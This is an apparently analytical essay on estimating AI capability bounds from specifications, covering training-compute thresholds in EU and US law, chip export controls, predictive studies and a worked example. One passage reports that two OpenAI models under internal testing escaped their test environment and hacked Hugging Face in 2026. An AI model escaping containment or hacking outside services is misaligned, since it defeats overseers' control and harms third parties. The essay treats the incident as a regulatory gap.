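An accurate list of tools can still mislead, because some tools can create others. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code in an isolated environment, the model wrote its own map readers, search programs and planners for each game. ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to escape the environment. "Code execution" on a specification sheet therefore covers any program that the model can write and the machine can run. If the machine has an open network connection, it also covers many online services.

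To set an upper bound, an outsider needs to know what the surrounding computers allow the system to do, and preferably how someone tested the restrictions. It is especially useful to know whether the system can only read or can also write. For example, an agent with only a stored copy of the internet can look up how to rent a server but can't rent one.

### Limits that remain when the tools are known

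Even if an outsider knows every tool, cost still limits what repeated attempts can achieve. If each try costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. At $50 a try, a 1% chance of success means an average of $5,000. A one-in-a-million chance means $50 million, which a government could pay but most users could not. OpenAI told reporters that its Navier–Stokes proof cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. As prices fall, the same budget buys more attempts, so the limit weakens.

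Time is a separate limit, because extra copies speed up only work that they can do in parallel. If each step depends on the previous step's result, 10,000 agents may be little faster than one.

Permissions can strictly limit a system however much computing it has. If an account locks after three wrong passwords, a system with a 1% chance per guess has at most about a 3% chance of getting in, provided the lock works and there is no other way in.

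The lack of a checker is harder to overcome with money. Lean can check a mathematical proof in hours, so thousands of failed attempts do little harm. To find out whether a new drug helps patients, researchers have to run a trial, which might take a year. If a system proposes 300 drugs, each with a 1% chance of working, at least one is likely to work, but someone has to pay for the trials and patients have to take the drugs that don't work.

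## How well do laws that use specification thresholds pick out capable systems?

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, models trained with more compute count as capable enough to be worth regulating, and models trained with less do not. Either classification can be wrong, and such laws have both burdened the developers of weak models and missed strong ones.

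### The rules in force

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users.

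California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ figure, which appeared earlier in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California and New York laws with a similar law in Illinois.

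The EU and California count computing differently:

| Computing used for | EU, 10²⁵ | California, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not counted |

These details can determine whether a model is above or below a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold, so a modest amount of reinforcement learning would put the model above it. An outsider whose compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of three can't tell whether the model is over the threshold.

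Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek's main round of reinforcement learning turned V3 into R1 using less than a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. If another company had done the same work on V3, it would have stayed below the one-third threshold.

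### The case for compute thresholds

In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made what is still the standard case for compute thresholds. They proposed using training compute as a first filter, to find the models that regulators should look at more closely, and not to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. Heim is also one of the four researchers behind the Joint Research Centre study, which lists four advantages:

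- More compute has generally gone with more capability.
- Developers can estimate the figure before training starts and know it before release.
- Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets.
- Compute costs money, so a high line mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

No test score has the second advantage. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pretraining.

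They accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened, and say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. They still think compute is the best measure available before release. They advise using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as training methods improve.

A single compute threshold can't keep marking both a fixed level of danger and the most advanced models for long. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, a threshold set at 10²⁵ FLOP to mark a fixed level of danger would have to drop to 10²² within three years. A threshold meant to mark the most advanced models would have to rise as long as leading developers kept using more compute. Much of the disagreement about whether regulators should raise or lower thresholds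 comes from this difference in purpose.

### The case against

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed threshold. Small new models were regularly outperforming large older ones. Hooker also pointed out that governments had given little evidence for the thresholds they chose, and that no model in use at the time had reached 10²⁶ operations.

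Governor Gavin Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that year. He warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but milder duties.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, traces the problem to the assumption in most of these laws that more advanced AI comes from larger pretraining runs. But by early 2025, companies were getting some of their largest gains from reasoning at run time.

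Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, describes three problems. One is that some kinds of training can add much more capability per FLOP than others. Pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, so a simple total worked reasonably well. OpenAI then produced o1, probably from GPT-4o and probably with less than 10% extra compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. Using the same extra compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

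The total also leaves out computing that helps a model indirectly. Meta trained its Llama 4 Maverick partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta's published figures give about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Maverick, well below the EU's threshold, and roughly 5 × 10²⁵ for Behemoth, well above it. A rule that counts only Maverick's own training leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities. The laws also generally don't count the computing used by reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took computing equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. That computing would count in the EU but might not in California.

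The last problem is that tools and computing at run time change what a finished model can do. A regulator can't fix this by counting training compute more carefully.

In its June 2025 report, the expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto considered training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes and to make sure they could update the threshold. SB 53 partly follows this advice by requiring a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027.

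### How defenders reply

Defenders of thresholds usually reply that a filter doesn't have to measure capability precisely. If it catches most of the models worth examining, tests can then assess what those models can do. Epoch AI largely agrees, and expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. Distillation fits this argument fairly well, since a small model can't learn from a very strong one until the strong one exists. If that larger model is above the threshold, the regulator at least knows about it.

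Defenders of these laws can also point out that a legislature can change the threshold. Epoch AI thinks this would be enough if better pretraining were the only change. But when developers add new kinds of training, the same total training compute can produce different capabilities in different models, and lowering the threshold doesn't correct for that.

Both replies hold only if the leading models are above the threshold or close to it. In December 2026, Anthropic gave a reason to doubt this.

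### Anthropic's statement about 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less. 机器之心 reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. It also reports that, in the article Anthropic published the same day, Kaplan argued that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

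The statement covers most of the year's models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forecaster Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He guesses that the models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 are below it. These guesses are based on prices and assumptions about hardware, so they could easily be wrong for any one model.

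backslashN reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, which are the stages that California's law names. The figure might still differ from the legal total, because the law adds up the original training run and every later modification. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then releases three updates, each built on the last with another 2 × 10²⁵. No single run reaches 10²⁶, but the third update's legal total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. If Anthropic counted each run separately, some of its models could be frontier models under California's law.

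Even with these doubts, 10²⁶ FLOP no longer works as an upper bound. An outsider who learns that a new Claude model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can't conclude that it is behind the frontier, because Anthropic has released frontier models below the threshold. The only evidence for this is Anthropic's own statement, which doesn't give a figure for each model. But since June 2026 Anthropic has also been asking for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring more of its own models under the law, so it doesn't seem to be seeking an exemption.

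A developer can be covered by SB 53 even if some of its capable models fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because training one model above it makes a company a frontier developer. If Fable or Mythos is above the threshold, Anthropic must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. But it must publish a report with a new release only when the release is a frontier model, so a very capable Claude model below the threshold would be exempt. A rival that kept every training run below the threshold would be outside the law altogether, however capable its models were.

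Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an earlier sign of this. After Ethan Mollick, a business professor, wrote about the model, Anthropic contacted him to say that it "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Yet it scored slightly higher on Anthropic's index than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month and called its largest model so far. Anthropic also told Mollick that its future models would be much bigger. They may well have been, but most of those it released in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

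backslashN worries most about international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less computing than their designers assumed, a secret project needs a smaller cluster, which is easier to hide. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Both of those inputs are also Nesov's guesses. The reply also gets weaker with each further gain in efficiency.

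### Models above the line that are not especially capable

The opposite error is easiest to see at the EU's lower threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, including V3's pretraining, which is well below the threshold. In DeepSeek's published results, R1, released only six months after the Llama model, scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with Llama's 51.1%. The threshold therefore covers only the lower-scoring model.

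Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models when Meta released it in July 2024, so the presumption was reasonable then. By late 2026 it was far behind the most advanced models, but its training compute will always be above the 10²⁵ threshold. A fixed threshold covers a growing number of outdated models unless their developers ask the Commission to remove them.

Forecasters expect the numbers to grow quickly. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that year how many there would be by the end of 2028:

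| Line | Models above it by the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 to 148 |

Even the low end for 10²⁵ is about five times the top of Erben and colleagues' range, which was 20 models. Another 2025 forecast, by Epoch AI, was for about 10 models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Both forecasts extrapolate from past growth in training compute. If developers can now build leading models with less than 10²⁶ operations, fewer models may exceed that threshold than the forecasts suggest. The law would then cover fewer weak models by mistake, but for the same reason it would miss more strong ones.

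An unnecessary designation means some testing and paperwork for the developer, which can contest the designation in the EU. A missed model may get no outside attention until something goes wrong, which is a reason to set the initial threshold low. But a regulator with a small staff can't examine 300 models properly, so a threshold that is too low could also lead it to miss the ones that matter.

### The H800 and DeepSeek-V3

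Export controls apply the same kind of reasoning to chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that met a minimum arithmetic speed and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The second condition was based on the assumption that chips with slower connections would be much less useful for training advanced AI, because a large training run divides the work among thousands of chips that constantly have to send each other results.

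Nvidia's H100 met both conditions. For the Chinese market, the company made the H800, which had the same arithmetic speed for AI work as the H100, more than three times the limit. But its connections ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, so the rule didn't cover it.

DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 for 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 of these chips, which works out to about 54 days. It designed the training around the chips' slow connections. It scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit, and sent each token to experts on at most four machines. It also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (15%) for communication.

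So the limit on connection speed made training more expensive but didn't prevent it. The rule relied on a specification that the manufacturer could lower cheaply and good engineers could work around. The US government reached a similar conclusion before V3 existed, and in October 2023 it dropped the condition on connection speed, which brought the H800 under the controls.

Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until that change, so the case doesn't show that DeepSeek broke the rule. Export controls may still limit what Chinese companies train, because the number of chips a company can get matters a great deal. At the speed of V3's training, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those 2,048 chips would take four and a half years. It's unclear how much the slow connections hindered DeepSeek overall, because nobody has published a matching run on H100s.

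Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rule. The H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100 but has more memory bandwidth, at 4 trillion bytes per second compared with 3.35 trillion. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text, so the rule made the chip less useful for training but left it well suited to running models, just as long reasoning at run time was becoming more important.

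### Proposed repairs

Lowering the US threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, as Anthropic proposes, would be the simplest change. It would cover many more of the capable models, although it is unclear from Anthropic's phrase "considerably less" how many of its own models would still fall below the threshold. California's revenue condition would keep the heaviest duties off small companies. The threshold would have to be lowered again as training methods improved, and DeepSeek-R1 would have been below 10²⁵ FLOP too.

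**Relative thresholds** move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a manageable number. But only a regulator with every developer's compute figures could calculate the threshold. One very large run could also raise it enough to exempt every other developer. Nesov guesses that a model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If so, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026.

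Combining compute with tests helps more, depending on how a law combines them. If regulators test only the models above a compute line, they can clear the weak ones but will miss any strong model below it. To include those, the law has to cover any model that exceeds either the compute line or a test score. The EU's AI Act comes close to this, because the Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. But someone then has to test models with modest specifications, including those that companies use only internally. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies and test unreleased models, which would help with the internal ones.

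Company-level triggers avoid the question of which model to count. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the law regulate developers that spend a lot on AI research, and cover everything those companies do. Anthropic's spending shows why this might work better than a limit on single runs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. One quarter's spending would pay for about 70 such runs, although much of it goes to serving customers. A company spending that much would still count as a large developer after any plausible improvement in training efficiency.

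A spending trigger would miss a small company that builds something dangerous from another developer's open weights. That gap seems acceptable for a rule about frontier research, since no rule based on a developer's size could close it, but regulators would need another way to deal with modified open models.

A law can cover the right companies but apply at the wrong stage of development. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI itself disclosed the hack and then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training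 or evaluation. It isn't clear that a different FLOP threshold would have helped, since OpenAI's request concerned the stage of development and the kind of incident.

Rules for inference are the least developed of these proposals. Setting a FLOP line for running a model, as the existing laws do for training, would probably catch the wrong uses. If the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran on a model with a trillion active parameters (an invented figure), writing their 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Reading their inputs would add to that, but the total could still be far below 10²⁶. A popular chatbot might use more than that in a day on recipes and homework. A better rule might depend on how much computing one customer uses for a single task. Cloud companies and AI developers can see this in their own records, but it isn't on a specification sheet.

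## Do several specifications together predict better than one?

Laws that use specifications mostly rely on a single figure, training compute, but an outsider often knows several other facts about a model. Combining specifications improves predictions, though usually only modestly over using size and training data alone. Predictions get much worse for models unlike those people have already tested.

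### Family, size and task

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, gathered 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The results covered 51 models in six families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model's family, its parameter count, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

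When they held out records at random, the network accounted for about 95% of the variation in the missing scores. But this is an easy test. If the records include a model's scores on a subtraction task with one example and with three, predicting its score with two takes little more than splitting the difference. The researchers made the test harder by holding out related records together:

| Results held out | Share of variation explained (R²) | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
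|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.95 | 5 |
| All of a family's results on a task | 0.89 | 7 |
| All results of several families on a group of tasks | 0.86 | 8 |
| All results of the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13 |
| All results of the largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27 |

Even in the third row, the network could learn from the same families' results on other tasks and from other families' results on the same tasks. An outsider who has only a new model's specifications has no such results. Predictions were poor in the last two rows, which come closer to the problem of bounding a new frontier model. The network also tended to overestimate, sometimes predicting a sudden jump in ability that didn't happen.

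### Data, architecture and developer

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested how much other specifications improve predictions based on model size and training tokens. They catalogued 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and no post-training. They started with a predictor that used only parameter and token counts, then repeatedly added whichever feature of the data or architecture reduced the error most, until no further feature helped.

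| Test | Average error when guessing the median score | With size and tokens | With the added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) | 16.9 points | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Across all the tests, the extra features reduced the error by 3% to 28%. Model size and the number of training tokens usually reduced the error more than all the other features combined. On GSM8K, they reduced it by almost 10 points, and the other features reduced it by about one more.

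The share of computer code in the training data was one of the most useful predictors. Models with more than about 20–25% code did better at programming but worse on several tests of everyday language. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When the researchers trained small models on different mixtures of data, the results mostly matched these patterns. Architectural details unrelated to size, such as how a model represents word order, had only minor effects.

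Some of the added features came from the models' outputs rather than from published specifications. Few developers publish their exact data mixture, so Liu and colleagues estimated it by having each model write thousands of texts from an empty prompt and sorting them by type. Someone without access to the model can't do this, and would probably gain less from the published facts alone.

Knowing a model's developer also helps predict its score. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation and the developer for about 14%. Compute, developer and release period together left 47% unexplained. Among models from the same developer, compute efficiency differed by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

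More detailed specifications can help to predict pretraining loss. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) trained a language model to predict loss from a training run's full settings, including the learning rate and batch size. Its error was 20–40% lower than a formula's using only model size and the number of training tokens, but the runs were small, with at most about 1.2 billion parameters. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) found that a general-purpose program for analysing tables could match or beat a language model at such forecasts in only seconds. They also registered a forecast for a public training run of a 535-billion-parameter model before the results came in, which is a much harder test.

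In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared specifications with early measurements. They gave language models the settings, description and code of 682 training runs, along with the first 20% of each run's results, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than repeating the last known value. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, barely better than the 0.62 for a program that used only the curve. On the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the program scored 0.13. About a third of that advantage came from the description and code. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

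### Forecasts from a written description

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can forecast benchmark scores. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers and wrote a description of each test, leaving out its name and all results. GPT-5 then predicted the score from the description. Its average error was just under 15 points, compared with 21 to 23 points for always guessing the average score.

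GPT-5 might have remembered some of the published results, so the researchers looked for leaks in several ways:

- They checked 60 descriptions by hand. None gave away the score, and only one failed the check for identifying names.
- They tested GPT-5 separately on papers from after its training data ended. The error was almost the same.
- They collected 79 results from brand-new papers and had GPT-5 forecast them before search engines had indexed the papers. The error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 when GPT-5 could search the web, leaving out any case in which it found the paper itself.

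These checks make it unlikely that memorised answers explain most of the success, but recognising names can still help. In a related experiment in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), GPT-5.5 predicted models' missing benchmark scores from those of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it was given the real names and 4.7 when it wasn't.

An average error of 15 points is too large for a useful bound on a single score. GPT-5 was better at telling which of two versions of a test would be harder, which may help researchers decide what to test first. The study varied the tests but not the models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 could predict an unfamiliar model's scores from its specifications.

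### Open models and overlapping specifications

Most of the models in these studies are open, because outsiders can't get enough facts about closed ones. Closed models may have better data and more post-training, so an upper bound fitted to open models could be too low for them. Liu and colleagues had few models above 50 billion parameters, and their method can't extrapolate beyond the sizes it was fitted to. Mertens and colleagues included closed models but had to use rough outside estimates of their compute. Leaving those models out did not change the overall pattern.

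Selection also affects lower bounds. Developers rarely release models that turn out badly, so a design that usually fails can look reliable if only its successes are public. Liu and colleagues corrected for one kind of reporting bias and still found only small effects of architecture, but they point out that nobody can correct for models that were never released.

The other danger is that specifications overlap. A company with a large budget tends to use more parameters, more data and newer methods all at once. Suppose that two specifications each have a correlation of a with the score, and a correlation of r with each other. Together they explain this share of the variation:

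R² = 2a² / (1 + r)

If a specification has a correlation of 0.6 with capability, it explains 36% of the variance in capability. Adding a second specification with the same correlation raises this to 72% if the two are uncorrelated, but only to 38% if their correlation with each other is 0.9. In the extreme case, a compute figure calculated from parameters and tokens adds no information beyond those two numbers.

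Overlap between specifications also makes it hard to tell which one matters. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 open models could track a character's mistaken belief. Parameters, training tokens and instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variation in scores, but only the parameter count had a statistically significant effect. The other two may still matter, since 41 models may be too few to separate the effects of the three.

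### A worked bound

Suppose that a small company releases an invented open-weight model called Heron on 1 October 2026, with these specifications:

- 500 million parameters, all active for each token.
- 500 billion training tokens.
- A filter that removed questions from public benchmarks from the training data.
- A calculator, but no other tools and no network access.

An analyst wants an upper bound on Heron's score on MMLU-Pro, where each question usually has ten possible answers. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10⁸) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. For a model from a small developer, the formula that Mertens and colleagues fitted is:

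ln(s / (1 − s)) = −21.10 + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + 0.69

Here s is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives zero, and C is training compute. The 0.69 applies to models released between July 2024 and March 2025, the latest in the data. For Heron, the right-hand side is −3.70, so s is 2.4%. Without the rescaling, the score is about 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

This estimate is for a typical model from early 2025, but an upper bound has to allow for a much better model, so the analyst multiplies the compute by several margins. The margins below are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

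| Reason for the margin | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may be very skilled | 61 | Gap between small developers and the most efficient one in the data |
| The model may have turned out unusually well | 6.4 | Square root of the 41-fold spread within developers |
| Training methods have improved since March 2025 | 32 | A tenfold gain per year for 18 months |
| Better elicitation, including long reasoning | 10 | Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models |

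Together the margins multiply the compute by about 125,000, which raises s to 58% and the ordinary score to 62%. The analyst can now write the bound:

*As of 5 December 2026, Heron cannot score above 62% on MMLU-Pro when it gives one answer per question. It may use any prompt, a calculator, up to 30,000 tokens of reasoning, and fine-tuning that takes less than 1% of its original training compute. This bound expires on 5 June 2027.*

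Any of the following would void it:

- The training data contained the test questions after all.
- Heron gets a search tool, a store of documents or help from a stronger model.
- Someone trains it further with more than 1% of its original compute.
- The company understated the number of training tokens. If the true number were three times as high, the same calculation would give 70%.
- Another model with similar compute and a similar release date scores above 62% under the same conditions.

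The expiry date is needed because people will find better ways to prompt and fine-tune Heron, although better pretraining methods can't change its existing weights. If elicitation also improved tenfold a year, six months would bring a 3.2-fold improvement, which is about half of that margin on a logarithmic scale.

The filter and the tool list don't appear in the calculation, so they don't lower the bound. They make it more secure by ruling out ways the system could exceed it, such as recalling memorised answers or searching the web.

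The bound depends heavily on the margin for better training methods. It would be 44% with Ho's low estimate of a twofold gain per year, and 78% with the high estimate of fiftyfold. Assuming a tenfold gain is fairly cautious for this test, because Mertens and colleagues measured a shared gain of only 7.5 times over roughly a year and a half. The slope of 0.789 also has a standard error of 0.19, which the margins don't cover.

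The capability boundary offers a rough check. It already reflects skilled developers and unusually good models, so only the last two margins are needed. Applying them brings Heron to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is 56%. However, the boundary study by Zhang and colleagues and the study by Mertens and colleagues use the same public leaderboard, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

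A bound of 62% is very loose for a model that would probably score about 12%, but it does exclude a score like GPT-4.5's, which was about 86% on the ordinary scale.

### Inability arguments and direct tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. An AI safety case can rest on an inability argument, the claim that a system is too weak to cause serious harm.

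*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument that divides the claim of inability into several "red lines", each a dangerous capability, and gives evidence that the system doesn't cross them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through the example of cyberattacks, deriving its proxy tasks from specific ways someone could use the model to cause harm.

The evidence here comes mainly from tests of the finished model. The Heron bound doesn't require access to the model, but it has to allow for everything the specifications leave undetermined. Both approaches need a margin because users may find a better way to elicit the model's capabilities than the testers did.

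A single test can make the bound much tighter. Suppose the analyst downloads Heron, runs MMLU-Pro and gets 14%. The analyst no longer needs margins for the developer's skill, luck and recent training methods, because the measured score already reflects all three. With only the tenfold margin for elicitation left, the bound falls from 62% to about 18%. A hundredfold margin would put it at 27%.

Results on other tests also help. When Ye and colleagues added a tenth of the largest PaLM model's results to the training records, their network explained 68% of the variation in the remaining results, up from 15%.

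Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar effect in more recent models. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model captured most of the differences between them. One of these roughly measures general ability, and the other separates models by the kinds of task they do well. The researchers then predicted the scores of 27 models, each time using only older models and a few of the new model's own results:

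| Known scores for the new model | Median error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 points |
| 5 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the known scores count as predictions with no error. In a separate test, the researchers hid half of each model's scores and measured the error only on those, which had a median of 4.6 points. That is still far smaller than the 50-point gap between Heron's estimated score and its upper bound.

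Half the errors are larger than the median, however, so the median error can't serve as a safety margin. Public scores may also come from weak elicitation, and a dangerous skill may have no public test at all. Predictions are least reliable for models that don't resemble any others in the data. If a new model's first few scores form an unusual pattern, an analyst should test the capability in question directly.
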